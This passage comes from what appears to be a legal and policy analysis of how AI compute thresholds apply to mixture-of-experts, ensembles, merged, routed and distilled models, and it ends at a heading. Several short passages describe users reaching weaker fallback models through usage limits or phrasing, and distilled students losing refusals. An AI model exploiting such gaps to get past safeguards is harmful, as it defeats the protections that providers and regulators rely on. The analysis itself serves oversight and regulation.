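At least one developer already uses the number of active parameters in the EU formula. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, does this to cross-check its hardware-based estimates. Its estimate for the larger Thomson model is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, the figure would be 7.1 × 10^23, far below the systemic-risk threshold.

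DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much closer case. Its pre-training compute is only 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the EU's threshold, and the EU also counts later training. At 49 billion active parameters, training on about a trillion more tokens would close that gap. In post-training, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a set of specialist models and then trained a unified one, so the total may well exceed 10^25. The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another, which matters for a model that accepts a million tokens of input. The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, which is ten times the gap between 9.7 × 10^24 and the threshold. Flash is a safer example, since its later training would have to use three times as much compute as its pre-training for the total to reach 10^25.

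Developers have continued to build larger and sparser models. The weights of one, Kimi K3, became public in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Training a model with these parameter counts would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens if only active parameters count, but after 0.6 trillion if all of them do.

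Counting active parameters measures compute correctly, but it can make a model look weaker than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Mixtral matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a dense model, while using only as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek reports that Flash, in its highest reasoning mode, performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, although its pre-training used only a quarter of the compute set by the EU's threshold. Some of that performance comes from long reasoning at run time, and DeepSeek found Flash weaker than its own Pro model on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Still, the result suggests that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP can miss capable models. Using total parameters would put such models over the threshold, but only by counting operations that were never performed. The Commission's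 power to designate individual models is a more direct remedy.

### Ensembles

An ensemble sends the same request to all of its members. A majority vote can settle questions with short answers. For longer answers, another model can rank them and choose the best, or write a new answer based on all of them.

Suppose a company separately trains five models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and lets them vote. Training them took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but no single model reaches that threshold. Each model can answer alone, so there are five models under Sun and colleagues' test. Erben and colleagues also recommend against adding up the compute, because combining answers changes no parameters. Even if a regulator added it up, the US state laws would not cover the ensemble unless it had at least 13 such models, which would total 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

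In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts networks as one model only if they have been trained together, at least partly, from end to end. Its example of two separate models in one system is a chat model and a safety filter that were never trained jointly. The rule is less clear when the step that combines the models' outputs is itself trained. For example, a company might leave five models unchanged and train a sixth to write a final answer from their drafts. Someone could argue that all six are one model because the sixth has learned to work with the others. Sun and colleagues' test more clearly counts six models, since the sixth also turns text into text.

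The five models might also be variants of one base model. The European Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the provider spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the base and 5 × 10^23 on each of five variants, and all of this counts towards one model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Five variants of one network could then face stricter rules than five separate networks that took almost four times as much compute. The provider could reply that each variant's extra training improved only that variant, so none has more than 8.5 × 10^24. The guidelines have no rule for parallel variants, and either reading is possible.

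### How much can an ensemble gain?

The exclusion of ensembles matters more if combining models produces much better results than the best member achieves alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a system that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 if the system uses repeated sampling, longer reasoning or larger ensembles. Erben and colleagues expect much smaller gains. They accept that an ensemble can outperform its members, citing a 2023 paper by Jiang, Ren and Lin on ranking and fusing answers. But they argue that ensembles typically gain no new capabilities and are unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of their members has them.

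Neither side measures the gain over the best member, and the factor of 100 in *Beyond Training* covers three different techniques. A simple calculation can at least show what the gain depends on. Suppose five models each answer a question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are correct is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a program can check whether an answer is correct, an ensemble of five models needs only one member to find a correct answer. If each member does so independently with probability p, the ensemble's probability of success rises to 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

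| Each member's success rate | Majority of five correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |

Majority voting makes good models more reliable, but it lowers accuracy on questions that most members get wrong. This fits Erben and colleagues' argument, which is weaker for tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. On those tasks, an ensemble can often solve problems that each member rarely solves, which could in practice amount to a new capability.

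These figures assume that the models make unrelated errors, but models that have learned from similar text probably share many mistakes. If all five members fail on the same questions, the ensemble gains nothing. If their answers coincide on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, voting raises a success rate of 70 percent only to 77 percent. Five independent attempts by a single model would also produce the figures in the table, so having different models helps only as far as they succeed on different problems. Five near-copies could have the same combined training compute, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, as five models with very different strengths, so the total would be a poor guide to what an ensemble can do.

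### Merged models

An ensemble of five similar models costs about five times as much to run as one of them. Merging avoids that cost by producing a single set of weights. It usually starts with models that have the same architecture and come from the same base, so that each weight in one model corresponds to a weight in the other. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights. Task arithmetic instead works out how each round of fine-tuning changed the base and adds the changes together:

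merged = base + a × (model 1 − base) + b × (model 2 − base)

The developer chooses a and b, which set the strength of each change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after fine-tuning on mathematics and 0.47 after fine-tuning on following instructions. If a and b are both 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. If both are 0.5, the merged weight is the average of the two fine-tuned values, 0.515.

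*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers made the smallest one. They trained two copies of the same snapshot, one on following instructions and the other on science and technology. They then merged the copies by task arithmetic and trained the result further by distillation.

A merged model runs without the models it was made from. By the test of Sun and colleagues, the merged weights are therefore one model, and the base and the two fine-tuned versions are three others if the developer keeps them. The European Commission would treat all four as one model if the same provider made them. Anyone else who merges published weights comes under separate rules for companies that modify a model.

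Because the Commission counts the compute that trained the combined weights, merging networks can have a different legal result from having them vote. Two networks trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each both stay below the EU's threshold if they vote. A model made by averaging their weights counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold, although it is no larger than either network and may be little better. Erben and colleagues warn that adding up all the compute exaggerates a merged model's capabilities, because merging generally brings diminishing returns. The provider could contest the presumption of systemic risk on that ground.

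### Does a shared base count twice?

The rule on combined weights is ambiguous when the merged models have a common base. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions with 10^23 each, and merges them. The total depends on how often the base counts:

- Counted twice: 2 × (8 × 10^24 + 10^23) = 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Counted once: 8 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^23 = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

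Only the first figure is above the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's guidelines do not settle which figure is correct. The Commission states only that the compute "used to train the combined model weights should be included". A strict reader could add up the compute from the full training history of each fine-tuned model, counting the base model twice.

Counting the base once is the better reading. The AI Act refers to the amount of computation used for training, and the provider performed the base model's operations only once. Double counting would also give absurd results when developers average several snapshots from a single training run, as they commonly do. If a run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer averaged ten snapshots from near its end, adding up the compute used to produce each snapshot would give almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the averaging takes hardly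 any compute.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding only the compute specific to each version. The European Commission (2025) said that their study and its companion reports had informed its guidelines. But the Commission left out their sentence about shared bases and departed from their advice elsewhere, for example by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A provider with 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a strong argument for counting the base only once, but no written assurance that the Commission will accept it.

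For a small model, the ambiguity makes no difference. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model has about 0.88 billion parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers and back. Its developers trained it on about 5.6 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even twice that is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

### Experts trained separately and joined later

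The hardest case combines merging with mixture-of-experts. A developer makes ten copies of a base model and trains each on a different subject. It then places the copies' feed-forward networks side by side in every block as experts, averages the remaining weights and adds a router. Finally, it trains the whole network so that the router learns which expert to use.

The ten copies are ten usable models until the developer joins them. They then become one model, because a feed-forward network taken out of its original model can't answer a question. The Frontier Model Forum also counts one model, but because the parts were trained together. If the developer skipped the joint training and used a fixed rule to select experts, there would seem to be ten models under the Forum's rule, but still one under Sun and colleagues' test.

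There is less agreement on the compute. Suppose the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the separate training of each copy took another 10^24, and the joint training took 5 × 10^23. There are at least three ways to calculate the total:

| Counting method | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest copy, plus joint training | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Every operation once | 1.85 × 10^25 | Yes |
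| Full history of every copy, plus joint training | 9.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues favour counting only the training compute of the largest member. In their example, a mixture-of-experts built from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each counts as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They reason that a mixture-of-experts, like an ensemble, mostly draws on capabilities its members already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this and thought regulators could change the rule if it happened.

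This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their rule for merging. If the developer averaged all the weights of the ten copies, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the compute specific to each copy, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet averaging preserves less of each copy than placing the experts side by side. The European Commission's rule also covers models that integrate existing weights, for example by using them as a starting point, and it has no exception that lets developers count only the largest set. Counting every operation once fits that wording best, and it puts the joined model above the threshold.

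A developer could avoid this result by distilling the ten specialists into one model instead of joining them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a large-scale version of this approach, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them. The Commission's exclusion for parent models applies even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model, so in the example with ten copies, the 10^25 FLOP of specialist training would not count toward the total. If the distillation took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the final model's total would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, although the developer had used just as much compute as before.

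## How should a product that switches between models be counted?

A router sends each request to one of several complete models. Usually only that model generates the answer, whereas in an ensemble every member contributes. The models behind one product name can differ widely in capability and in how often they comply with harmful requests, and users may not know which one answered.

### How a router chooses

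*RACER* (2026), a paper on reducing routing errors, describes the standard design. For each available model, the router calculates a score that predicts how well that model would answer the request, and it selects the model with the highest score. Because the usual aim is to save money, many routers also subtract a penalty for cost. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, give the rule as choosing the model with the highest value of

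q − λ × c

Here q is the predicted probability of a correct answer, c is the predicted cost in cents, and λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose a large model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly and costs 4 cents, while a small one has an 80 percent chance and costs half a cent. If λ is 0.02, the large model scores 0.82 and the small one 0.79, so the large model is chosen. If λ is 0.05, the large model scores 0.70 and the small one 0.775, so the small model is chosen. An operator can therefore move traffic from one model to another by changing only λ.

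To train such a router, developers typically collect many requests, record how well each model answered them, and train a predictor on the results. Some train on people's preferences between answers instead. Another kind of router sorts requests by topic and assigns one model to each. Products also switch models for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a user reaching a usage limit or a safety filter flagging the request.

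### One name, several models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a prominent early case. In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions, and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from everyday use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. After a user reached the usage limit, a "mini" version of each model handled further questions.

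The name GPT-5 in ChatGPT covered four models and a router. OpenAI presented the four as successors to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini, which it had named separately. It also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, but this was gpt-5-thinking with more parallel computation at run time, so it was not a fifth model. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for that setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy.

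According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an individual's reconstruction of events, OpenAI wrote on 2 September 2025 about routing conversations that showed "acute distress". On 27 September, users reported that ChatGPT was also sending some conversations to an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety, without telling them. The head of ChatGPT confirmed the new routing the next day.

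OpenAI planned to merge GPT-5's capabilities into a single model, but its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that automatic routing continued that November. OpenAI still used routing with GPT-5.5, when subscribers on two of the paid plans could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a mini model, according to OpenAI's help pages. An organisation's administrator could also redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, so two customers using the same product could get answers from different models.

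In the current version of ChatGPT, the user's plan and settings determine most of the switching. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026, a paying user who selects "GPT-6" gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level except the highest, Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. Users on the free and cheapest plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they press the button for harder questions. Subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance automatically move to GPT-5.6. In ChatGPT Voice, a speech model can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or longer reasoning, so two models may contribute to one spoken answer.

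Anthropic switches models mainly for safety. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers that check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag a biology request to Fable 5 or 5.1, the less capable Opus 5 answers it. Requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switches from Opus 5.5. In both cases, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Customers who connect their own software to Claude must set up the fallback themselves.

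Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Counting by product gives two models and counting by weights gives one, whereas GPT-5 is one product with several sets of weights.

### Three ways to count

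A regulator could count each model on its own, count the routed product as one model, or do both. The table applies these methods to a product with two separately trained models. Training the two models took 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU example, and 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations in the California example.

| | Each model alone | Product as one model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units counted | 2 | 1 | 3 |
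| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Neither model is above it | Product is above it, at 1.1 × 10^25 | Only the product is above it |
| California threshold of 10^26 operations | Neither model is above it | Product is above it, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Only the product is above it |
| Documentation | One set for each model | One set for the product | One set for each model and one for the product |
| Incident reports | Depend on the class of the model involved | Depend on the class of the product | Cover the product and identify the model involved |

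EU law is most naturally read as counting each model in the product separately. The same is probably true of California's law, even though it defines a model more broadly. Under the AI Act, each general-purpose model in the product therefore needs its own documentation, but there is no obvious rule against combining several sets in one document.

Adding up the compute of a routed product would also have odd results. Companies such as OpenRouter and Microsoft sell routers that choose among models from several developers. If their products counted as single models, a reseller could exceed the EU's threshold by offering two models it had no part in training, then fall back below it by removing one. The sum would be a poor measure of capability too, since most requests use only one model.

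Counting each model alone leaves a gap in incident reporting, however. Suppose a company's flagship took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its separately trained fallback model took 5 × 10^24. A user reaches the flagship's usage limit, and the fallback model then helps with something seriously harmful. The EU's reporting duty for systemic-risk models applies to the flagship but not to the fallback, although both answered under the same name in the same conversation. California's duty to report critical safety incidents also applies only to frontier models. If the flagship had supplied part of the harmful answer before the switch, the company might still have to report, but it would need records of which model wrote what to establish this.

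The best solution is probably to determine each model's legal class by its own training, without adding up the models' compute, and to require the provider to test the product as a whole and record which model produced each answer. Anthropic's labels show that such records are practical.

OpenAI's recent safety documents already separate the models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, gives separate safety scores for Sol and Luna. It also distinguishes the August versions, used in ordinary chats, from the July versions, which have the same names and remained in the coding and work products. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most usage, and the capability tests at the highest. The safety and capability results therefore describe the same weights under different conditions.

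### Is the router part of a model?

Under Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5's trained router is a separate, narrow model within the same system, much like a trained safety filter. The router contains parameters, and the product may need it to produce an answer, but GPT-5's models could answer without it, and developers could reach gpt-5-thinking directly. The router also performs a complete task of its own, which is to choose a model based on the conversation.

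The GPT-5 router fits the test poorly in one respect, because Sun and colleagues expect a model's parameters to stay fixed after release, but OpenAI trained the router continuously. The router could therefore send more requests to a weaker model from one week to the next, even if the models that evaluators had tested stayed the same.

Including the router would add very little to the compute counted toward legal thresholds. Training a router with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the router were left out, the European Commission could probably still examine it, because the Commission's powers of access extend beyond the model.

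The design in *MoP* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is harder to classify. It splits an existing language model into two stretches of blocks. The first stretch processes every token. A small trained router then chooses between the original second stretch, which has 14, 18 or 40 blocks depending on the model, and a two-block substitute trained to imitate it. If the substitute's confidence in its next-token prediction is too low, the original blocks take over. In tests on four models with 1,260 questions, the substitute produced between 36.5 and 48.9 percent of the tokens. Output was 13.7 to 18.2 percent faster, and the changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

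MoP is best counted as one model, because neither second stretch can process a request without the first. A single answer also mixes tokens from both paths, so an evaluator cannot attribute it to one of them. A mixture-of-experts, which also routes tokens inside a network, is likewise best counted as one model. A critic could count MoP as two models, because the first stretch can produce text with either second stretch, and the two paths would agree on the most likely next token only 80 to 84 percent of the time if the short one handled everything. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, so they do not show whether the short path also preserves a model's refusals of harmful requests.

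### What is the failure rate of a routed product?

Suppose model A complies with 0.5 percent of harmful requests and model B with 5 percent. If 20 percent of harmful requests go to B, the product's average failure rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

A user whose requests always reach B still faces a rate of 5 percent. This is realistic, since ChatGPT's free users always get Luna. An average over free and paying users would not give the actual rate for either group.

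The GPT-5 card provides real rates for such a calculation. In a test that inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6 percent. The table shows how the average changes with gpt-5-main's share of these requests.

| Share going to the weaker model | Average in the invented example | Average with the GPT-5 rates |
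|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 6.6% |

What matters for safety is the share of harmful requests each model handles, which can be very different from its share of all traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early report that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. But the classifiers that trigger the fallback are designed to pick out dangerous requests. If 1 percent of all requests concerned cyberattacks and the classifiers caught 90 percent of them, the fallback model would handle 90 percent of the requests about cyberattacks, even though these would make up only 0.9 percent of all traffic. The fallback model's behaviour would then largely determine the product's safety on that subject.

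Testing only through the product's normal interface can miss failures in a rarely used model. If B receives 1 percent of requests, a test with 1,000 harmful prompts will reach it about ten times. If B fails on 5 percent of such prompts, there is a 60 percent chance that none of those ten will expose a failure. A malicious user can reach B more often by using up his allowance or phrasing his requests so that the router sends them there. Outside testers may also struggle to reach a fallback model directly. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* reports that users could not select the mini model that OpenAI introduced as a fallback in July 2026.

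Calculating an average therefore requires knowing what share of requests each model receives, and finding the worst case requires testing every model that a user can reach. The worst model may differ from one kind of harm to another. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of August 2026, Sol gave unsafe answers to 23.5 percent of prompts about gore, compared with 13.5 percent for the smaller Luna, but Sol did better on non-violent crime, with 0.3 percent against 1 percent. Failure rates also don't measure how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests, so one request that gets through to Mythos 5.1 could be more dangerous than several that Opus 5 answers.

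Fallbacks also complicate capability tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators used Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly got refusals on those prompts unless they enabled a fallback. Suppose the filters flag 10 percent of tasks, Fable solves 80 percent of the others, and Opus would solve half of the flagged ones. The score is 77 percent with the fallback and 72 percent without it, and neither figure measures how Fable alone would do on all the tasks.

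### How reliably do routers choose?

Research on commercial routers gives little reason to assume that they send each request to the right model. Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs tested six routers in 14 settings on 800 questions covering subjects such as coding, mathematics and office work. They compared each with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made the cost equal. The routers were all less accurate than the random choice, by between 1 and 10.5 percentage points, though the smallest difference could be due to chance. The routers also failed to beat random choice among models available to them, so newer models in the random pair did not explain the result.

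Question difficulty had little effect on which model the routers chose. On a scale from 0 (no relation between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability) to 1 (a perfect relation), no router scored above 0.2. In five settings, routers tended to send questions that needed longer answers to cheaper models, although those questions were usually harder.

Wang and colleagues trace much of this to developers judging routers by their accuracy for a given cost. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. A strong model of ability 2 has a 46-percentage-point advantage over a weak model of ability 0 on a question of difficulty 1. At difficulty 5 the advantage is only 4 points, because both models will probably fail. A router that has to save money therefore gains little by sending the hardest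 questions to the strong model. In their data, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the strong model got the second-hardest fifth of questions than when it got the hardest fifth.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) also finds that routers choose badly on hard questions and favour the model with the best overall record over the one suited to the question. On average, the model they picked was wrong 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Part of that ratio is unavoidable, because a question counts as hard when few models can answer it. If nine out of ten models fail on a hard question and one out of ten fails on an easy one, even a router that picks at random will be wrong nine times as often on the hard question.

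These studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe, and Wang and colleagues did not test the routers inside ChatGPT or Claude. A router that recognises dangerous requests may work better than one that predicts how difficult a request is. But a provider that relies on a router to keep harmful requests away from a particular model needs to measure how often the router fails.

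## Does a distilled or compressed model count as a new model?

Developers often make a cheap model from an expensive one by training a smaller network to imitate it (distillation), storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or removing parts of it (pruning). A distilled model usually has its own weights and runs without the original, so it is a separate model under Sun and colleagues' test. A quantised or pruned copy also runs on its own, but its weights are derived from the original's, and the test doesn't settle whether the copy is a new model. Whether a law covers the result depends mostly on training compute, and the total differs greatly between the three methods.

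### How the three methods work

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher answers many requests, and the developer trains the student to predict the text of those answers token by token, as in ordinary training. Developers often generate more text than they need and keep only the best, such as solutions that reach the correct answer. This method requires only the teacher's outputs, so a company can use another company's model as the teacher, although the terms of service may forbid it.

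A second kind uses the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities instead of a single chosen token. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens. The teacher gives them 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the student 50, 30 and 20 percent. Then D is about 0.085. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring D closer to zero, the value for a perfect match. The student learns more from each token this way, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. But the developer needs those probabilities, which normally means using its own model or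 one with public weights.

Quantisation leaves the architecture and the number of parameters unchanged. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. Stored in 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory instead of 60. Quantisation takes little or no further training.

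Pruning removes the weights, experts or whole blocks that seem to contribute least. This usually damages the model, so developers then train what remains, often by distillation from the original.

### How much does a student keep?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects figures on how much distillation can reduce a model's size and training compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the early language model BERT. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. In another set of experiments, the best distilled models performed as well as ordinarily trained models that used 2.5 times as much compute.

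Only the last of these figures measures how much compute distillation saves at a given level of capability, which is what matters for a compute threshold. The others compare a student model with its teacher, and a student can be ten times smaller because it is also less capable. All the figures come from studies published before 2025, so they are a weak guide to current models.

A student can also be useful without copying its teacher exactly, as MoP's two-block substitute shows. If the substitute agreed with the original blocks on 82 percent of tokens, independently each time, the two would choose the same ten tokens in a row only 14 percent of the time. Yet using the substitute for part of the text reduced accuracy little or not at all.

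A student model can sometimes outperform a model trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method called kickstarting, in which trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may later outperform them. In one experiment, the kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the training steps and eventually exceeded that agent's final performance by 42 percent.

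A distilled or compressed model can inherit the original's capabilities without its safeguards. A student learns to refuse harmful requests only if its training data includes refusals, and selecting the best outputs can remove them. For example, a developer who keeps only correct answers to chemistry questions discards every refusal. The teacher may also depend on separate filters, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs around Fable. These would keep some dangerous answers out of the student's training data, but the student would not include the filters themselves. A quantised copy is more likely to keep the original's refusals because it starts from the same safety-trained weights, though rounding can change any behaviour. The developer of a student therefore needs to test its safeguards separately, even if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's.

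### A worked example under the EU's rules

The European Commission leaves the parent model's training compute out of a student model's cumulative total, but it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples that were discarded.

Suppose a provider has a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It trains a dense student with 30 billion parameters, starting from random weights, on 5 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, at 2 operations per active parameter per token, which took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the provider generates k tokens for every one it keeps, the student's cumulative total is

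9 × 10^23 + k × 8 × 10^23 FLOP

| Teacher's text | Tokens generated | Compute for generation (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it public | Any number | Excluded | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Private, all kept | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, one in ten kept | 20 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, one in twelve kept | 24 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

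The total passes the systemic-risk threshold when the provider keeps less than about one token in 11.4, although the student's size and amount of training data are the same in every row. Stricter selection may well produce a better student, which is some reason to count the discarded text. But counting it also gives a provider whose teacher wastes a lot of text a higher total than one that achieves the same quality efficiently. The total also excludes the teacher's own 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is probably the best clue to what the student could have learned.

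Near the threshold, the result can depend on details that the guidelines leave open. If the provider keeps one token in twelve and publishes only the 2 trillion it kept, counting just the 22 trillion that are still private gives a total of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The European Commission doesn't specify whether rejected text still counts once the accepted text is public. It does exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data, so a provider that could describe 4 trillion of the 24 trillion tokens as a failed experiment would lower its total to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference between rejected text and a failed experiment seems to be whether the provider had to generate the text to obtain the text it used, which an outsider would find hard to check.

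The estimates are also uncertain. The Commission accepts a 30 percent error margin, so the true value behind a reported 8.9 × 10^24 could be as high as 1.16 × 10^25. If the provider is a customer using another company's model as the teacher, it may not know how many active parameters the teacher has. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would also pay $200 million for 20 trillion tokens of text. Generating that much text is more practical for a company that runs the teacher itself.

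Distillation on probabilities usually produces a lower total because the teacher can process existing text without discarding any. Processing all 5 trillion tokens once would take the teacher 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.9 × 10^24. The guidelines don't mention this case, but their general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Quantising the teacher would reduce the cost of running it but not the count, since the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of floating-point precision.

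### Why a pruned student has a higher total

The provider could instead make the 30-billion-parameter student by cutting down the teacher and training it on the same 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission counts the compute behind reused weights, so this pruned student's total would be at least 2 × 10^26 + 9 × 10^23, or about 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, even though the pruned student is the same size as the one trained from random weights and may be no more capable.

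A provider could challenge this if it used the original model as a teacher to repair the pruned one. The original would then be a parent model in distillation, and the Commission excludes the compute that trained such a parent, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This would conflict with the rule on reused weights, which would count the 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The better reading is that the exclusion applies to what the student learns from the teacher's outputs and does not override the rule on reused weights. Otherwise, a developer could exclude almost any model's original training compute by pruning the model slightly and doing a little distillation.

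A quantised model is easier to classify than a distilled one. It keeps the original weights in rounded form, so the compute used to train the original still counts towards it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, lists quantisation and pruning alongside distillation as ways to obtain high capability without a large training run. All three can make a capable model cheaper to run, but only distillation into new weights clearly lets a developer leave the original training out of the EU's compute total.

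### Does the student belong to its teacher's lifecycle?

The calculation may not matter if the same provider makes both models, because a provider's later work on a model is part of that model's lifecycle. The European Commission says techniques such as distillation and quantisation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets the term "model" broadly. On this reading, the student in the example is a further version of a teacher that already poses systemic risk, so the stricter duties would apply to it even if its own total were only 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

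The guidelines also support the opposite reading. A lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, which the Commission describes as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. A student that starts from random weights and trains on 5 trillion tokens has its own such run. Also, if the student belonged to its teacher's lifecycle, excluding the teacher's compute would make no difference to a provider distilling its own systemic-risk model, because the student would be covered anyway.

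This second reading is more convincing for a student with new weights, while the first fits quantised and pruned copies well. But the Commission has not drawn that distinction, and its mention of distillation gives it grounds to treat all three alike. The choice of reading affects documentation as well as testing and incident reports. The AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A provider that openly releases the student would keep this exemption only if the student counts as a separate model rather than as part of the teacher.

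Including the student in the teacher's lifecycle would also mean treating identical models differently. If an unrelated company trained the same student on the same outputs, the student would not be part of the original provider's lifecycle, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would again depend on the student's compute. In either case, the student would probably be a general-purpose model, because 9 × 10^23 FLOP is above the lower threshold of 10^23.

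### How California's wording applies to a student

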